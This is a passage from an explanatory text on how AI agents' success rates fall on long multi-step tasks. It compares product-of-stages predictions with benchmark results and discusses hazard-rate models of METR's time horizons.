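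The two measures differ because most of the extra failures occur in chains where the agent has already failed. Multiplying the rates in the bottom row would give 4%, which would make the agents seem to succeed four times as often as independence predicts. The same runs can therefore fall slightly below the prediction or far above it, depending on which success rates are multiplied.

Jin and colleagues didn't set out to test the product model and didn't calculate a predicted success rate for chains. They considered whole-chain results less informative because one missed bug fails the chain. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs when the developers' fixes for earlier bugs were already in place. This removed many chains in which attempts to fix several bugs fail together, so the 20% may not hold for ordinary bug sequences.

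Jin and colleagues also tried to count the failures that earlier edits caused. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same model had fixed when the developers' earlier fixes were installed. They attribute all 318 to the agent's accumulated errors, but some would occur by chance. If every attempt had a 60% chance of fixing the bug, regardless of earlier edits, then about 60% of the bugs a model failed to fix on one attempt would be fixed on another. Separating chance from the effect of earlier edits would require several attempts at each bug under both conditions.

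Individual cases show how an incomplete fix can cause a later failure. In one chain, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. Its later fix was correct but failed a test that relied on the missing changes. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to one shared file, such omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. It may be unfair to blame the agent for some of these failures, because later tests can rely on changes that were never requested in the earlier bug report.

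The agents' conversation history seems to have mattered less than the state of the code. Agents normally started each bug with a fresh conversation. When they kept the previous conversation, average success per bug was 36.9%, almost the same as with a fresh one.

(An appendix in *ChainSWE* casts some doubt on the size of the fall. It breaks the results down by the datasets that supplied the bugs and gives declines of 2 to 10 percentage points. No weighted average of these could produce the 22-point fall in the main results, and Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

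In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences. They divided the histories of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as a new feature. In the separate condition, the agent began each milestone from the project's correct code. In the continuous condition, it worked from one milestone to the next, building on its own changes. Scores were above 80% on separate milestones, but the best continuous score was 38.03%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the separate condition and 21.1% in the continuous one.

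These scores give partial credit, so they aren't probabilities of success. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass (recall) and the share of its changes to test results that are improvements (precision). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over milestones. In continuous work, agents fully completed a much lower share of milestones, at most 13.37%.

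Testing the product model would require the full-completion rate for each separate milestone, a prediction that accounts for the dependencies between milestones, and the share of runs in which the agent completed every milestone. If agents fully completed each separate milestone 80% of the time, the model would predict complete success in only about 4% of runs on an average project of 14 milestones. Even with all the required data, a handful of runs might therefore reveal little, because seeing no complete successes would be consistent with a 4% success rate and with a much lower one.

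The results are still good evidence of history dependence, because compounding can't lower an average score per milestone. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding required features at a nearly steady rate, but damage to existing functions lowered their scores more and more. Part of the fall may come from counting the same error several times, since a function that breaks early can cause test failures at later milestones until the agent repairs it.

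### A running total, one number at a time

In software projects, it is hard to tell whether an agent does worse because of its past errors, the length of its history, or a change in the work. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes in their running-total task, where the model looks up the number for one word per turn and adds it to a total. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured how often the model updated the total correctly on turn 100. They judged each update against the previous total in the conversation, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

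Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1. This effect of length shrank as models got bigger, and had nearly vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. But accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

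This is the most direct evidence of history dependence, because the turn, the task and the length of the conversation all stayed the same. But self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs were free of errors, because it begins only after a mistake, when the run has already failed. Whole-task success depends on r_i, the success rate of a step when all earlier steps succeeded.

That rate must also have dropped after the nearly perfect first turn, because even Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in most runs. The longer history may be part of the reason. The first turn may also be easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy the number it looks up. On later turns, it also has to find the old total and add to it.

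When lookup and addition were tested separately, models were almost perfect at both over many turns. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers that the researchers supplied, and it was lower still in the full task, where they also had to look the numbers up. A prediction based only on lookup and addition would be close to 100%. This would be far above the accuracy on the full task because neither test requires keeping a running total.

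Past errors can affect whole-task success when an agent has a chance to repair them, as it often does in practical work. Sinha and colleagues examined records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks for signs that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They acknowledge that judging steps on these tasks is subjective. The records cover only failures, so they can't show how often agents recovered from mistakes.

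Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or that deleting earlier reasoning from the conversation may have made each answer more independent of the previous ones. Gemma3 models that were asked to think step by step still did worse after wrong answers.

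Other remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when those turns contain everything the model needs, as they do here because they include the latest total. Asking models to recheck their earlier work helped Gemma3 at first, until the longer answers filled the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A majority vote among several answers helped only slightly, although it helped more in the Towers of Hanoi. This may be because the same errors kept recurring across answers, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test for this.

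Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps models could perform in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave a model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. The table gives the lengths reached by three reasoning models from 2025 and the error rate per step that each length implies under the product model.

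| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success (measured) | Error per step (product model) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

By this calculation, all three models get more than 99.8% of steps right, so a test of single steps would barely distinguish them. Yet GPT-5's longest list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This is the "illusion of diminishing returns" in the paper's title. A model that gets 50% of steps right completes a one-step task half the time. To complete tasks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, it has to get 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% of steps right. Each improvement is smaller than the last, although each doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time.

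The inferred error rates are valid only if the model adds the numbers one after another, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in principle add many of them in parallel. They therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again let models complete much longer chains.

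### Mathematics problems in a chain

Mathematics problems allow a closer match between the separate tests and the full task. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues made this comparison with Compositional GSM, a set of chained school problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) applies the idea to longer chains and 25 reasoning models. It links two problems by replacing a number in the second with an expression that uses the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer is 12 and the second problem contains the number 20, the 20 becomes "the first answer plus 8". A model that solves the first problem then has exactly the original second problem to solve.

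A chain counts as a success only if every answer in it is right, and the predicted success rate is the product of the model's pass rates on the individual problems. Unlike APIFlow-Bench, this test has no optional subtasks, so it is a full test of the product model. Measured success was substantially lower than predicted.

The size of the shortfall varied widely. The table covers chains of five problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its predictions are the average single-problem accuracy raised to the fifth power. This approximates the prediction in *R-Horizon*, which multiplies the accuracies on the individual problems.

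| Model and year of the competition | One problem | Five problems, predicted | Five problems, measured | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% | 0.72 |

The Qwen model was almost equally good at single problems from both years, but its success rate on chains of problems was close to the prediction for one year and far below it for the other. The same model can therefore have different horizon residuals on different sets of problems. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a few unusual ones could also have a large effect on the result.

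Passing a number from one problem to the next caused relatively few errors. Most of the increase in errors came from mistakes within individual problems, and models often stopped after answering only some of them. *R-Horizon* finds that accuracy drops sharply once a model's reasoning exceeds a certain length, and that models seldom go back to check earlier problems. Models also divided their reasoning badly, for instance by thinking too long about some problems. All the problems in a chain share a single response limited to 64,000 tokens, while a problem on its own gets the whole response. The shortfall could therefore come partly from the shared token limit, as well as from lower success late in a run.

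Training could remove much of the gap. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on single problems, linked pairs or chains of four, then tested it on chains of eight from MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The predictions again use average accuracy, here raised to the eighth power. They are rougher than those for the AIME because only MATH500 problems with whole-number answers can form chains.

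| Further training | One problem | Eight problems, predicted | Eight problems, measured | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% | 1.6 |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% | 2.1 |
| Linked pairs | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% | 0.2 |

Training on single problems made the model slightly better at single problems and slightly worse at chains, so its residual rose. Training on chains of four improved single-problem accuracy by only one percentage point but raised success on chains of eight from 11.8% to 50.6%. The product model predicts that the improvement in single-problem accuracy would raise success on chains of eight by about five points. Nearly all of the gain must have come from something that single-problem tests don't measure, such as dividing effort sensibly and continuing to the last problem.

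## What does the fall in success on longer tasks say about failures along the way?

Researchers can multiply stage success rates only if they have divided a task into stages and tested each one. For most tasks, they know only whether an agent succeeded and roughly how long a skilled person needs. If longer tasks have more components, the fall in success with length might still show how failures build up. In the available data, average success falls more slowly with length than the product model predicts, but this could happen even if every task followed the model.

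### Task length as a count of components

Suppose a person takes m minutes over each component, and an agent fails each one independently with probability e. A task that takes the person t minutes has t/m components, so

P = (1 − e)^(t/m) ≈ exp(−ht), where h = e/m

The hazard rate, h, is the rate of failure at a given point in the task if none has happened before it. The approximation becomes exact as the components get smaller, so a constant hazard rate is the product model in continuous time. If the hazard rate is 1% per human minute, success is 55% on one-hour tasks and 30% on two-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate, just as doubling the number of components does.

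Most of the data come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt them. For each agent, they fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the time humans took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Across successive agents, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

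When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

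The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how many components it has. METR would not treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the work splits trivially into independent pieces. This excludes the tasks that best fit the product model. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that difficulty for AI models barely changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant, the expected number of failures would grow fifteenfold over that range.

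The times people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it hasn't yet failed, it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

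The model's formula for the longest feasible task, with minutes in place of components, also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and Ord considers the difference within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

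Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others, although they had one adjustable number instead of two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

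METR's 50% and 80% horizons also doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. In the web version of the essay, Ord points out that all horizons grow by the same factor only if the hazard rate falls by that factor at every point in a task. This is true whether or not the hazard rate is constant, so the matching doubling times are evidence about how models improve but provide little evidence about the shape of the curve.

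The human results did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

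### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026), in a blog post on Peto's paradox and AI agents, tested a model in which the hazard can change with time. Peto's paradox is that whales, with vastly more cells than people, don't get cancer at vastly higher rates, probably because they have better error correction. Hamilton asked whether agents on long tasks show anything similar. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis:

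P = exp(−(t/L)^c)

L sets the time scale and c sets the shape. The hazard is constant when c = 1, falls over time when c is below 1, and rises when c is above 1. At c = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

The fitted shape parameter was below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

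These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded by the Weibull curve's shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every model. The curve's better fit was not enough by itself, because the curve has an extra adjustable parameter.

If an AI agent with a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a person with a shape of 0.37 have the same 50% horizon, the Weibull formula gives the agent a 6% success rate and the person 20% on tasks ten times that length. A constant hazard would give 0.1%. On tasks a tenth of that length, the order reverses, with 74% for the person, 84% for the agent and 93% for a constant hazard.

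Hamilton warns that he estimated two correlated quantities from limited data. He also notes that the time a task takes humans is nearly inseparable from its difficulty in METR's results, so success falls with length partly because longer tasks are harder. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A more human-like shape would have explained this, but the model's fitted shape was close to that of other models.

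### Why the 99% horizon depends on the curve

METR's logistic curve becomes a log-logistic curve when we plot it against time itself:

P = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b)

T is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. Hamilton found that this curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well. Each fit better for seven language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's curve. The table compares them for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes. The slope is chosen so that the two curves also agree at 10%.

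| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 hours | 12.3 hours | 12.3 hours |
| 50% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 15 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 87 seconds | 5 seconds | 91 seconds |

At 99% success, the log-logistic horizon is about 18 times as long as the Weibull one. Ord gives a similar factor, 20, for the curves fitted to METR's data. On short tasks, the failure rate is roughly proportional to t^0.6 under the Weibull curve and to t^1.1 under the log-logistic, where t is task length. Cutting failures tenfold therefore means making the task 46 times shorter under the Weibull curve and 8 times shorter under the log-logistic.

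The factor depends on the success rates at which the curves agree. If they agreed at 20% and 80% instead, the gap would be only about fourfold at 99% and twelvefold at 99.9%. Hamilton reports that his fitted curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80%, then differ tenfold and eventually a hundredfold as the required success rate rises. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

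### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks. METR compares one-hour tasks with four-hour tasks, and doesn't check whether an agent is still on course one hour into a four-hour task. Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. Hamilton and Ord nevertheless read the curve as a description of what happens during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that such differences can make constant hazards look like falling ones. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for the agent and half are easy. The agent has a half-life of 30 human minutes on the hard tasks and 8 human hours on the easy ones, and the hazard is constant within each task.

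| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Average if doubling the length squared it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | – |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 20% |
| 8 hours | about 0% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

Treating the average column as a single survival curve gives a hazard of 1.2% per minute at the start, 0.6% after an hour and 0.16% after four hours. The hazard seems to fall because the agent's successes include many hard tasks at half an hour but are nearly all easy tasks at four hours.

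Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that mixtures of constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. Mixtures of rising hazards can also produce these curves. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazards, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for leading models. More data of the same kind would not show whether hazards fall, stay constant or rise, because even a perfectly measured curve is compatible with all three.

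(A slope above 1 is more informative. The log-logistic hazard then rises at first, which no mixture of constant hazards can produce. Zhao's estimates for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are slightly above 1 on METR's original set of tasks, but below 1 on the larger set.)

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can distinguish between these explanations. If an agent succeeds on a particular task with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². If the task has length t and a constant hazard h, p² = exp(−2ht), which is also the chance of success on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This holds for both hard and easy tasks, so it also holds on average for any mixture of them.

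In the example, both runs of a two-hour task succeed 36% of the time on average, the same rate as one run of a four-hour task. If all two-hour tasks were instead equally difficult and the hazard really did fall during each of them, the average success rate of a single run could still be 45%, but both runs would succeed only 20% of the time. A single run succeeds that rarely only on tasks of more than ten hours, over five times the length.

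One can therefore find the longer task length at which a single run succeeds as often as two runs both succeed at the original length, and divide it by the original length. The ratio is 2 if the hazard is constant. With a Weibull hazard inside each task, it is 2^(1/c), where c is the shape parameter, which gives 3.2 for a shape of 0.6 and 1.4 for a shape of 2. Zhao proves more generally, without assuming the Weibull formula, that the ratio is at least 2 if the average hazard never rises as a task goes on.

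METR's results suggest that success depends heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time on each of the rest, two runs on the same task would both succeed 42% of the time, compared with 25% if every task had a 50% chance of success. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of METR's combinations of task and model, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

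Zhao estimated the ratio from METR's published runs. The original set, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 has 228. They share 155 tasks, so the second set is not an independent check on the first. The table shows Zhao's estimates converted to length ratios for the four leading models that appear in both sets, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Ratio, Time Horizon 1.0 | Ratio, Time Horizon 1.1 |
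|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.3 (1.1–1.6) | 1.4 (1.2–1.8) |
| GPT-5 | 1.2 (1.1–1.4) | 1.4 (1.2–1.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4 (1.2–1.7) | 1.3 (1.2–1.5) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 1.4 (1.2–1.8) |

All of these intervals lie below 2, which suggests that hazards rise during a task. In the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, no model in either set had an interval entirely above 2. The repeated runs therefore provide no support for falling hazards, although they don't rule them out.

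The conclusion that hazards rise depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. If they share a fault, such as a broken server, they succeed and fail together more often, which makes the ratio too small.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same at every length.
- Whether METR ran a task more than once must not depend on its difficulty in a way that varies with length. In one of Zhao's examples, selection of this kind raises the ratio from 2 to 3.3.
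- The curve for single runs must be log-logistic.
- A one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer one.

To reduce the effect of shared faults, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, which are groups of runs that started at least an hour apart. On the original tasks, the intervals for all five leading models stayed below 2. On the larger set, only five of the ten leading models had enough such runs, and the intervals for three of those five stayed below 2. Faults that persist from one batch to the next would still bias the result.

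The two sets differ most when the analysis includes only tasks with measured, rather than estimated, human completion times. Three of the five leading models on the original set still have intervals below 2, but none of the ten on the larger set does. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the typical ratio also moves closer to 2. Zhao suggests that a different mix of tasks or errors in the human times could be responsible but could not determine which. Random errors in the times would normally make the ratio too large, so they would tend to hide a rising hazard.

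Even a ratio reliably below 2 could have two explanations. Agents may become more error-prone as they work, as in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues. Or tasks may become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, without agents becoming more error-prone during any single attempt. Telling these apart requires running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, for example by stopping it after one, two and four stages. Zhao's paper is also very recent, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

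### What extra length costs

When failures cluster in certain tasks, average success falls less as tasks get longer than the product model predicts. In the two-type example, going from two hours to four lowers average success from 45% to 36%, while the product model would square 45% to get 20%. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, making a task ten times as long has the same effect as only about four times as many components would in the product model. The beta distribution gave a similar result for attempts that were good or bad throughout, but here the variation is between tasks.

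Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show the same pattern. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Squaring the first figure would give 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring would give 5%. These comparisons are rough because the two groups may contain different kinds of work, and success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems.

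The smaller drop in average success doesn't make any particular task easier. In the example, an agent's chance of completing a hard task still falls from 6% to 0.4% when the length doubles. Retrying also helps less when tasks vary in difficulty. Three attempts at a two-hour task produce at least one success 59% of the time, compared with 84% if every task had the same 45% success rate.

Differences in difficulty also slow the rise in average success as models improve. Suppose the hazard halves every four months, the doubling time Newsroom America gives for METR's horizons. Under a constant hazard, success on tasks of any fixed length would rise from 10% to 90% in about 18 months. The same rise would take about 23 months with the log-logistic curve in the table above and 30 months with the Weibull curve. Task length changes when the rise happens but not how long it takes, as with the number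 of components in the product model.

The choice of curve matters most for forecasts of high reliability. A twentyfold difference in the 99% horizon equals 4.3 doublings, which is about 17 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, or two and a half years if it doubles every seven. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

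Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tasks without a failure. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Clustering could also make both curves wrong at low failure rates. If 2% of even the shortest tasks need something an agent can't do, its success rate stays below 99% at every length, whatever its hazard rate on the rest.
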